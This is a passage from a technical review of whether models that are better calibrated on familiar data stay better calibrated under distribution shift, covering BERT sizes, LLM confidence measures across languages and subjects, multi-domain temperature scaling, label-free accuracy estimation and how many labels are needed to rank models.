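Pretrained models are not always better calibrated on familiar data. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.095 for BERT on newsgroup posts, against 0.040 for a small convolutional network that was less accurate. Their shifted posts came from topics outside the training classes, so no prediction on them could be correct, and the results can't show whether the smaller network would stay better calibrated under shift.

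Desai and Durrett also trained BERT and RoBERTa with and without label smoothing, then tested them with and without temperature scaling, which gives four versions of each model per task. On familiar data, the order from best to worst calibrated was the same for both models on all three tasks: ordinary training with temperature scaling, ordinary training alone, label smoothing alone, and label smoothing with temperature scaling. The rank correlation between that order and the one on shifted data is 0.4, −0.8 and −1 for BERT on the three tasks, and 1, −0.4 and −0.6 for RoBERTa.

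These reversals can be large. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing raised RoBERTa's ECE from 0.018 to 0.088 on SWAG, the familiar data, but lowered it from 0.119 to 0.021 on HellaSWAG, the shifted data. As with the image models, lower confidence hurt calibration on familiar data and helped it under shift.

### Small and large versions of BERT

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, tested five sizes of BERT, from 4 million to 110 million parameters. They also tested ALBERT, which has as many layers as the largest BERT but shares parameters across layers and has only 12 million. The table gives ECE on the language inference task, without temperature scaling.

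| Model | Trained and tested on SNLI | Trained and tested on MNLI | Trained on SNLI, tested on MNLI | Accuracy in that last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.196 | 0.48 |
| BERT-Mini | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.156 | 0.57 |
| BERT-Small | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.58 |
| BERT-Medium | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.63 |
| BERT-Base | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.70 |
| ALBERT | 0.009 | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.67 |

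Of the six models tested on SNLI, BERT-Tiny was the second best calibrated, behind ALBERT and slightly ahead of BERT-Base. When the same models were tested on MNLI, BERT-Tiny was the worst calibrated. The rank correlation between calibration on the two datasets, calculated from Dan and Roth's unrounded figures, is 0.26. For models trained on the Quora questions and tested on tweets, it is 0.54. Neither correlation is statistically significant with six models.

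The low correlation arose because the models had not trained on MNLI, rather than because MNLI's sentences favour different models. When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, their rankings on SNLI and MNLI had a correlation of 0.94, which would have been low too if the sentences were the cause. The contrast is weaker for paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.77 when each model was trained on the dataset it was tested on and 0.54 under shift.

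Among the five BERTs, size had little consistent relation to calibration on familiar data, and smaller models were sometimes better calibrated. On film reviews, ECE rose steadily with size from 0.045 to 0.081. Under the shift from SNLI to MNLI, larger models were generally better calibrated, and after temperature scaling ECE fell with each increase in size, from 0.183 for BERT-Tiny to 0.041 for BERT-Base. This resembles the reversal by size within families of image models. Accuracy probably explains much of the reversal among the BERTs, since the accuracy gap between the smallest and largest grew from 0.07 on SNLI to 0.22 on MNLI.

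Temperature scaling made the full ranking of six models less reliable for language inference, where the correlation fell from 0.26 to −0.26, and more reliable for paraphrases, where it rose from 0.54 to 0.71. After scaling, the models' ECEs on SNLI were all between 0.008 and 0.014, so their order there meant little.

### What counts as familiar data for a general model

A general language model learns from a huge and varied collection of text that its developer usually does not disclose. Outsiders often can't tell whether a test question resembles the training data, or even whether it appeared there. Researchers therefore need a stand-in for in-distribution data.

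For a language model, familiar data can mean a language or benchmark that the model has probably seen a lot of. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, had no access to the exact training data of Meta's Llama 3, so they estimated how familiar each language was from its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. On Belebele, a set of reading questions in 122 language variants, the correlation between that share and Llama 3's Brier score, where lower is better, was −0.59. Llama 3 therefore tended to give better probabilities in more familiar languages, but the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

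Researchers can instead treat the data they used to train or adjust a model's confidence as in-distribution. For example, *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give better-calibrated confidence on mathematics problems, then tests them on hard science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Its method had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on both GPQA and TriviaQA, at both model sizes tested. The paper does not make the same claim for SimpleQA.

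*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits a calibration correction on one of three question sets and tests it on all three. Sometimes a correction fitted on a different set worked better than one fitted on the test set's own domain. The paper attributes this to some domains having too little consistent miscalibration to fit a reliable correction, so a correction from a domain with a stronger bias in the same direction works better. Researchers also apply such corrections to AI judges, which grade other models' answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) fits a separate correction for each judge and source domain.

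Fitting a correction to a model's predictions requires labelled examples. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits a separate correction for each of three areas of biology, and warns that this can't be done for a new type of experiment with no past results. Even after correction, every model had its worst Brier score in the same area, but this doesn't show whether the models ranked in the same order across areas.

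A model's accuracy in a subject may also be an unreliable guide to how familiar the subject is. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) found that, across 33 models, accuracy was lowest on applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on those same subjects.

Some developers still fine-tune models for a narrow purpose, which makes in-distribution data easier to define. These "decision models" output a probability for each option so that users can set a threshold. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tests such models on equivalent questions in different languages and finds that the same threshold becomes less reliable outside English. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares new decision models with existing ones on general, medical, legal and financial questions. Every new model had a lower ECE than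 every existing one in all four domains. However, the new models' developers ran this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than an independent one. It also doesn't show whether the order within each group stayed the same across domains.

### Probabilities and stated confidence can rank models differently

An image classifier has one obvious confidence value, but a language model has several. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) distinguishes three, using the question "What is 952 − 55?" and the answer 897. The first is the probability the model gives to the answer itself. The second is the probability it gives to "True" when "True/false" is added after the answer. The third is a confidence the model states in words, such as "61%".

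*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reviewing later work, concludes that stated confidence and confidence from the probabilities of tokens (words or parts of words) measure different things. A ranking of models by calibration on one may therefore be wrong for the other, even without any shift in the data.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured this on 80 models with MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model gave a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also had another language model estimate confidence from hedging words such as "probably". For models that provide token probabilities, they calculated a further measure from the whole response:

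$$\text{conf} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Bigr),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If half the tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.60, the confidence is 0.77. The measure includes the explanation, so it can be low because the model could have worded its reasoning in many ways, even if it was sure of the answer.

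Tao and colleagues' tables include all three measures for thirteen closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The rank correlation between the models' ECEs, calculated from those tables, is 0.73 for stated numbers and token probabilities, and 0.95 for stated numbers and hedging words. The token-based ranking is similar to the others overall but can differ near the top. For example, xAI's Grok-3-beta was better calibrated than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when measured by stated numbers (ECE of 0.081 against 0.176) but worse when measured by token probabilities (0.164 against 0.074).

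Post-training may cause some of these differences. Tao and colleagues write that it improved every measure in the Qwen3 family. But in their table, at all six sizes with both a base and a post-trained version, post-training lowered ECE when confidence was taken from the model's stated numbers and raised it when confidence was taken from token probabilities. Which version is better calibrated therefore depends on which kind of confidence a user reads.

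One small comparison shows that whether one model stays better calibrated than another across domains can also depend on the type of confidence. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports the ECE of two small models on school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

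| Model and type of confidence | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, stated | 0.218 | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.372 |
| Gemma 2-2B, stated | 0.549 | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.267 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, probability of "True" | 0.133 | 0.091 | 0.117 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2-2B, probability of "True" | 0.395 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.104 |

When confidence is measured as the probability of "True", Llama is better calibrated than Gemma on all four datasets. When the models state their confidence, Llama is better calibrated on GSM8K and MMLU, and Gemma on ARC and TruthfulQA. The difference on ARC is only 0.013 and could easily be chance, but the difference on TruthfulQA is much larger, at 0.105. Choosing the model with the better calibrated stated confidence on MMLU would therefore have meant choosing the worse calibrated one for TruthfulQA.

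### From English to other languages

Few studies directly test whether the general models that are better calibrated on familiar data are also better calibrated on unfamiliar data. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) treats whether models assess themselves consistently across domains as an open question and cites only early evidence. Tao and colleagues cover many models but only one benchmark, and they don't use ECE to compare subjects.

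Zhou and colleagues report enough data to calculate how well a ranking of models by calibration in English holds in other languages. They tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMMLU, a human translation of the MMLU questions, sampling 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option and calculated ECE with ten bins. The four-option questions cover the same subjects in every language, so differences in subject matter should have little effect.

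| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in the other languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | +0.185 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 | +0.171 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | +0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | +0.055 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 | +0.066 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | +0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | +0.103 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | −0.014 |

The rank correlation between ECE in English and average ECE in the other languages is 0.76, just enough to be significant with eight models. The ranking held this well mainly because the models were so far apart in English, with ECEs spanning 0.24. Calibration tended to worsen more in the other languages for models that were better calibrated in English (the correlation between English ECE and the change is −0.70), which made the ranking less stable.

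Qwen3 is the main exception, as it ranked third in English and hardly got worse in other languages. The change was more than three times as large for its predecessor, Qwen2.5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the breadth of training explains the difference, since Qwen3's training data covered 119 languages and Qwen2.5's covered 29. But Qwen3 also had twice as much training data overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of languages.

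Llama 3's calibration worsened under shift because it became underconfident, whereas image classifiers usually become overconfident. In English, its mean confidence was 0.59 and its accuracy 0.61. In other languages, they averaged 0.35 and 0.41. Aya, a model trained for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

A developer often has to choose a model for a single language, where ECE is less stable than its average over languages. Zhou and colleagues list every language's ECE for six of the models, all except Qwen3 and Olmo3. The next table gives the rank correlation between these six models' ECEs in English and in each other language, and the model with the lowest ECE in each language. The last column gives the number of models with accuracy below 0.25, the rate expected from guessing.

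| Language | Rank correlation with English | Best calibrated | Models below guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.89 | DeepSeek | 0 |
| Portuguese | 0.83 | Llama 3 | 0 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | DeepSeek | 0 |
| Bengali | 0.60 | Llama 3 | 2 |
| Hindi | 0.60 | Llama 3 | 2 |
| Italian | 0.54 | DeepSeek | 0 |
| Yoruba | 0.37 | Llama 3 | 3 |
| German | 0.31 | DeepSeek | 0 |
| Indonesian | 0.20 | Qwen2.5 | 0 |
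| Japanese | 0.20 | Qwen2.5 | 2 |
| Korean | 0.14 | Qwen2.5 | 2 |
| Swahili | 0.14 | Phi | 1 |
| Arabic | 0.03 | Qwen2.5 | 1 |
| Chinese | 0.03 | Qwen2.5 | 2 |

All 14 correlations are positive, but their mean is only 0.40. Averaging each of the six models' ECEs over languages first gives a correlation of 0.77. The mean is 0.67 for the five western European languages and 0.26 for the other nine. Llama 3, the best calibrated in English, is the best calibrated in only four of the other languages. Using it for every language would give an average ECE 0.09 higher than using the best-calibrated model for each.

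Some of the weakest correlations may have little to do with calibration. Mistral answered 0.1% of the Bengali questions correctly and DeepSeek 1.1% of the Korean ones. Random guessing would do far better, so these models probably did not answer in the expected form. In the six languages where every model beat guessing, the mean correlation is 0.59. The figures for Llama 3 in Chinese are also suspicious, because an ECE of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with a mean confidence and an accuracy that are both 0.23.

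Zhou and colleagues also compared calibration across the layers of each model. They applied the model's final step to the output of earlier layers and read off the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave. In English, calibration improved with every layer. In nearly all the other languages, it was best a few layers before the last, from about the 24th of Llama 3's 32 layers, and then got worse. A developer who chose a layer by its calibration in English would therefore pick the last one, which is not the best calibrated for most other languages.

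### Separating right answers from wrong ones in different subjects

In the largest comparison of recent models across subjects, Cacioli gave 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli scored the models by AUROC, which measures something slightly different from calibration. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. Like the 2021 referral test, AUROC depends only on how a model orders its answers by confidence, so a stable AUROC ranking would not guarantee a stable calibration ranking.

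The models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones best on applied and professional subjects (mean AUROC 0.750) and worst on formal reasoning (0.655). The rank correlation between the models' scores on these two groups is 0.62, calculated from Cacioli's table without GPT-oss-120B, which stated a usable confidence on only about a third of the questions. The correlation falls to 0.48 without four Gemma 3 models that did badly on both groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 32 models on applied subjects and 22nd on formal reasoning, though it completed only 981 of the questions.

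Measurement noise probably makes these rankings look less stable than they are. The models in the study are accurate, so a typical model made only about 20 mistakes in each group of subjects, and AUROC depends heavily on those few answers. Cacioli split the questions randomly in half and found that the models' overall AUROCs were reproducible, with a correlation of 0.87 between the halves, but that each model's pattern across subjects was not.

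Studies differ even in the subjects on which models best separate right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues found better separation on reasoning subjects such as mathematics and physics than on law and history. They used different benchmarks from Cacioli and, unlike Cacioli, asked for a short step-by-step analysis before the answer. Working through a calculation may help a model give lower confidence to its wrong answers, which would raise AUROC on mathematics more than on law.

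Twenty of Cacioli's models had also taken an earlier set of tests, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The correlation between their AUROC rankings on those tests and on MMLU was 0.00. Both the questions and the way of expressing confidence differed between the tests, so the comparison can't show which difference changed the ranking.

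## Estimating the order from shifted data when in-distribution scores are not enough

A developer who can't rely on ID scores to rank models may be able to use labelled data from other shifted settings. In the 2022 assay, ECE on corrupted images or on other shifted datasets predicted ECE under shift better than ECE on clean images did. Unlabelled data from the new setting show how far each model's confidence has fallen, but the developer has to estimate its accuracy. With a small labelled sample from the new setting, the developer can measure both, with some sampling error.

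### Labelled data from other domains

A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* proposes that a model should have multi-domain calibration, which means being calibrated in each training domain separately. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another of the same size, the classifier is calibrated on the two hospitals together but not on either one. It probably relies on a spurious feature, one whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

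A model that is calibrated in each of several hospitals is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients. The paper's proof for hospitals outside that mixture covers a simple case, in which the features are normally distributed and the classifier turns a weighted sum of them into a probability.

An example with two features shows how the proof works. One feature is reliable: its average differs by $m$ between ill and healthy patients, with variance $v$, in every hospital. The other is spurious, so its difference $m_i$ and variance $v_i$ depend on the hospital $i$. If the classifier gives them weights $u$ and $w$ and uses the standard sigmoid function, it is calibrated in hospital $i$ only if

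$$u\,m + w\,m_i = u^2 v + w^2 v_i.$$

When $w$ is zero, this is the same equation in every hospital. A nonzero $w$ can satisfy it in two hospitals but, barring a coincidence, not in a third. In general, a classifier that is calibrated in more than twice as many domains as there are spurious features must ignore all of those features, so it is also calibrated in every other domain of the same kind.

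Real data may not meet these conditions. A network may use hundreds of spurious features, while Camelyon17 has only five hospitals. The proof also assumes that data are unlimited and that the hospital does not directly affect the label. The second assumption would be false if two hospitals used different criteria for the same diagnosis. The paper describes its theory as motivation for the method, not a full justification.

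The experiments mostly measure accuracy. In one, the researchers trained 300 models on coloured digits and tested them on data where the link between colour and digit was reversed. Models with lower average ECE over the training domains tended to be more accurate on the test data, with a correlation of −0.92 between ECE and accuracy. On Camelyon17, fine-tuning an ordinary network with a penalty for calibration error in each training domain raised accuracy at the unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. Multi-domain calibration therefore seems useful for finding accurate models, but these results don't show that it finds the model that will be best calibrated at a new hospital.

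Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, try to improve calibration directly. They fit a separate temperature on each labelled domain, then train a linear regression to predict that temperature from the network's internal representation of an image. They use the regression to set the temperature for each new image, so a blurred photograph can get a higher temperature than a sharp one.

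The experiments covered ten combinations of network and dataset, using ImageNet-C, the cell images in RxRx1, and the landmark photographs in GLDv2. The table gives the lowest and highest ECE among the networks, averaged over domains not used for calibration.

| Dataset | Networks | No correction | One temperature | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 4 | 0.041–0.069 | 0.040–0.065 | 0.039–0.046 |
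| RxRx1 | 3 | 0.207–0.262 | 0.118–0.138 | 0.051–0.054 |
| GLDv2 | 3 | 0.110–0.139 | 0.097–0.108 | 0.090–0.098 |

In all ten combinations, the three methods had the same order on the unseen domains as on the domains used for calibration, with the multi-domain method first. This order was much more stable than the rankings in earlier sections, probably because the calibration data here already included shifted domains. The ImageNet-C test was also fairly easy, because the calibration data were clean images and corruptions at severities 1 and 5, and the unseen severities, 2 to 4, lay between these. A theorem in the paper bounds the error on a new domain, but the bound gets looser as the domain becomes less like any mixture of the familiar ones.

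The multi-domain method also makes the choice of network less important. On RxRx1, the gap in ECE between the best and worst of the three networks is 0.055 without correction and 0.003 with the method. The ranking becomes less predictable, however. For the four networks on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between familiar and unseen domains is 0.8 without correction and 0.2 with the method, because the corrected networks are so close together.

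### Mean confidence and an estimate of accuracy

If the developer has unlabelled data from the new setting, they can calculate each model's mean confidence on it. Subtracting an estimate of the model's accuracy on that data gives an estimate of its signed gap. Any error in the accuracy estimate causes an error of the same size in the gap estimate.

| Model | Mean confidence | Estimated accuracy | Estimated gap | True accuracy | True gap |
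|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| G | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The accuracy estimate is 0.03 too low for F and 0.02 too high for G. These errors make G look better calibrated than F, when F is actually better calibrated. The accuracy ranking is still correct, since F is more accurate than G in both columns.

Errors that the models share are less likely to change their order. If both estimates were 0.03 too low, correcting them would shrink both gaps by 0.03, and G would stay ahead. The order could change only if the correction made one of the models underconfident.

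The simplest version of Guillory and colleagues' method for estimating accuracy under shift assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence. The estimated gap between confidence and accuracy therefore always equals the in-distribution gap, and the method reproduces the in-distribution ranking. A useful estimate of accuracy needs information beyond the model's average confidence.

### Accuracy from disagreement between models

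Disagreement between models is one such source of information. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same data, varying only the randomness in training. The share of unlabelled test inputs on which the two networks disagreed was close to their error rate.

Their explanation is that a large ensemble of such networks is well calibrated. Suppose that for each image in a group, 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". If the ensemble is calibrated, "cat" is right for 80% of these images and "dog" for 20%. A randomly chosen network is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By the same calculation, two randomly chosen networks agree with probability 0.68, so the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 0.32.

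Under shift, "cat" might be right for only 60% of these images and "dog" for 20%, with the rest showing other animals. Accuracy would fall to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, so the error rate would be 0.48, but the networks' disagreement rate would still be 0.32.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The theory guarantees a good estimate only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires labels, which could be used to measure the error rate directly. When they tested an ensemble of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its calibration got worse as disagreement increased, both on CIFAR-10 and on a shifted dataset, CINIC-10. Calibration was also worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs where an estimate would be most useful. The error rate still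 rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can be informative even when the theory doesn't explain why.

Baek and colleagues use disagreement between models without requiring it to equal the error rate. They calculate how often each pair in a large set of models agrees, once on ID data and once on unlabelled shifted data. If the pairs' agreement rates fall on a line after the change of scale from *Accuracy on the Line*, the models' accuracies should fall on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Putting a model's ID accuracy into that line's equation gives an estimate of its accuracy under shift.

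*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes the same procedure. For example, with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5 on the probit scale, an ID accuracy of 0.90 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.74 under shift.

The accuracy estimate depends only on a model's ID accuracy and the shared line, so two models with the same ID accuracy get the same estimate. Their estimated gaps differ only if their mean confidence differs. If one model lies two points above the line, its gap will be 0.02 smaller than estimated.

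### Good accuracy rankings with poor calibration

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy for two of the better methods. The agreement method comes from Baek and colleagues. The threshold method sets a confidence level so that the share of ID inputs above it equals the model's ID accuracy, then estimates accuracy under shift as the share of shifted inputs above that level.

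| Shifted dataset | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| RxRx1 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.926 | 0.742 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 | 0.503 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.530 | 0.052 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 |

The order estimated from agreement was almost perfect on some natural shifts and nearly reversed on others. The method probably failed on Camelyon17 because ID and shifted accuracy do not follow a line there, as Miller and colleagues found. Baek and colleagues suggest checking whether agreement on ID and shifted data follows a line before trusting the estimates. This check requires no labels.

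Agreement worked even where calibration was poor. Yu, Li and colleagues found much higher calibration error on two shifted datasets, ImageNet-R and RxRx1, than on ImageNet. The error was highest on RxRx1, yet agreement ranked models by accuracy better there than on ImageNet-R. This supports Kirsch and Gal's view that good calibration does not explain why disagreement is informative. The result is less surprising for the agreement method than for the original one, because the agreement method needs only a shared line.

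Accuracy estimates with a correlation of 0.979 may still rank models poorly by calibration. Suppose four models have true accuracies of 0.25, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.63, and a method estimates 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The rank correlation is 1, but the errors range from 0.02 to 0.05, which can reorder models whose gaps between confidence and accuracy differ by 0.03. ODP-Bench does not rank models by estimated calibration, so it does not show how often this would happen.

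### From one average to calibration at every confidence level

Even an exact signed gap can miss calibration errors that cancel out. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that, for a classifier with two classes, a method that could predict accuracy perfectly on any subset of the shifted data could also calibrate the classifier perfectly. The developer would group inputs with the same score, split each group by predicted class if necessary, and use the accuracy on each part to work out how many inputs are positive. The fraction of positives in the whole group is the correct probability for that score. The converse also holds, so predicting accuracy on every subset is as hard as calibration.

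Available methods predict only overall accuracy well, so they have to make assumptions about accuracy at each confidence level. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) rescales the accuracy of each in-distribution confidence bin to match an estimate of overall accuracy under shift. If that estimate is three-quarters of in-distribution accuracy, a bin's accuracy of 0.90 would be rescaled to about 0.68. This gives a calibration target without labels for the shifted data, but the target will be wrong if, for example, the shift mostly affects high-confidence answers.

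When only the class frequencies change, no accuracy estimate is needed. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) reweight the labelled ID examples to match the new frequencies and calculate calibration error on the result. If a disease has become twice as common, each scan of a sick patient counts about twice as much. A developer could rank models by these estimates. However, the method assumes that scans of sick patients look the same as before, so it would not be valid for a hospital that also has a different scanner.

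Some assumption like this is unavoidable. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves it with two possible worlds in which every new input looks the same, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, a method must give the same probability in both, so it will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

### How many labels separate two models

Suppose two models are both overconfident and their signed gaps under shift differ by 0.03. With plenty of unlabelled data, their mean confidences are known almost exactly, so labels are necessary only to estimate the difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

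$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.03}\right)^2 s^2 \approx 8{,}700\,s^2$$

labels, where $s^2$ is the variance of the difference for one labelled example or, with separate samples, one from each.

| Test | $s^2$ | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, both models 70% accurate | 0.42 | 3,700 for each model |
| Same sample, exactly one model right on 20% of inputs | 0.20 | 1,700 |
| Same sample, exactly one model right on 10% of inputs | 0.10 | 870 |

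Testing both models on the same inputs takes fewer labels because inputs that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference in accuracy. The same labels can be reused for every other model in the pool. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take nine times as many labels. Comparing ECE instead of signed gaps would also usually take more labels, because the binned estimate is biased on small samples.

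Someone who only needs to pick a model can manage with fewer labels. In the last row of the table, the model that looks better after 100 labels is actually better about 83% of the time, rising to about 97% after 400 labels. These figures assume the labelled sample is representative. A hundred scans from one week or one machine could easily give a misleading order.

### An audit of language-model judges

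*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests whether a simpler signal can show that a calibration correction will work in a new domain. Thirteen language models judged answers from eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarization, by giving each answer a probability of being correct. The researchers fitted corrections for each judge in one domain and tested them in another, making 1,176 transfers in total.

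The signal was the accuracy gap, the difference between two domains in the share of correct answers. In the main experiment, it had a correlation of only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling, a common correction. With answers from a second language model, the correlation was 0.09.

An example from the paper shows why the signal is weak. A judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75. In the first domain, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are correct. In the second, these percentages are reversed. Half the answers are correct and the mean score is 0.5 in both domains, so the accuracy gap and the signed gap are both zero, but the judge's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5.

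A gap between a judge's mean score and the share of correct answers can still prove that calibration has failed. For example, if the share of correct answers falls from 0.70 to 0.50 while the mean score falls only from 0.70 to 0.65, the signed gap is 0.15 and the calibration error must be at least that large. A test based on this bound rejects a correction only when sampling error can't explain the gap. Estimating each average to within 0.05 at the required level of certainty takes 1,266 labels per domain. In simulations with 1,024 labels, the test detected only 13% of the corrections whose calibration error exceeded 0.10, so passing it does not show that a correction is safe.

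Using labels to fit a new correction worked much better. Platt scaling fitted in the old domain gave a worse Brier score than the judge's original scores in 34% of transfers, but fitting it with only 16 labels from the new domain reduced this to 12%. The new labels made less difference for temperature scaling, reducing the share from 13% to 9%. The choice of correction therefore accounts for much of the difference between Platt scaling fitted in the old domain and temperature scaling fitted with the new labels.

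So few labels can help because the judges started out badly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39, so even a rough correction was an improvement. Ranking requires more precision, because with 16 labels the standard error of an accuracy near 0.70 is about 0.11, far too large to separate two models whose gaps differ by 0.03.
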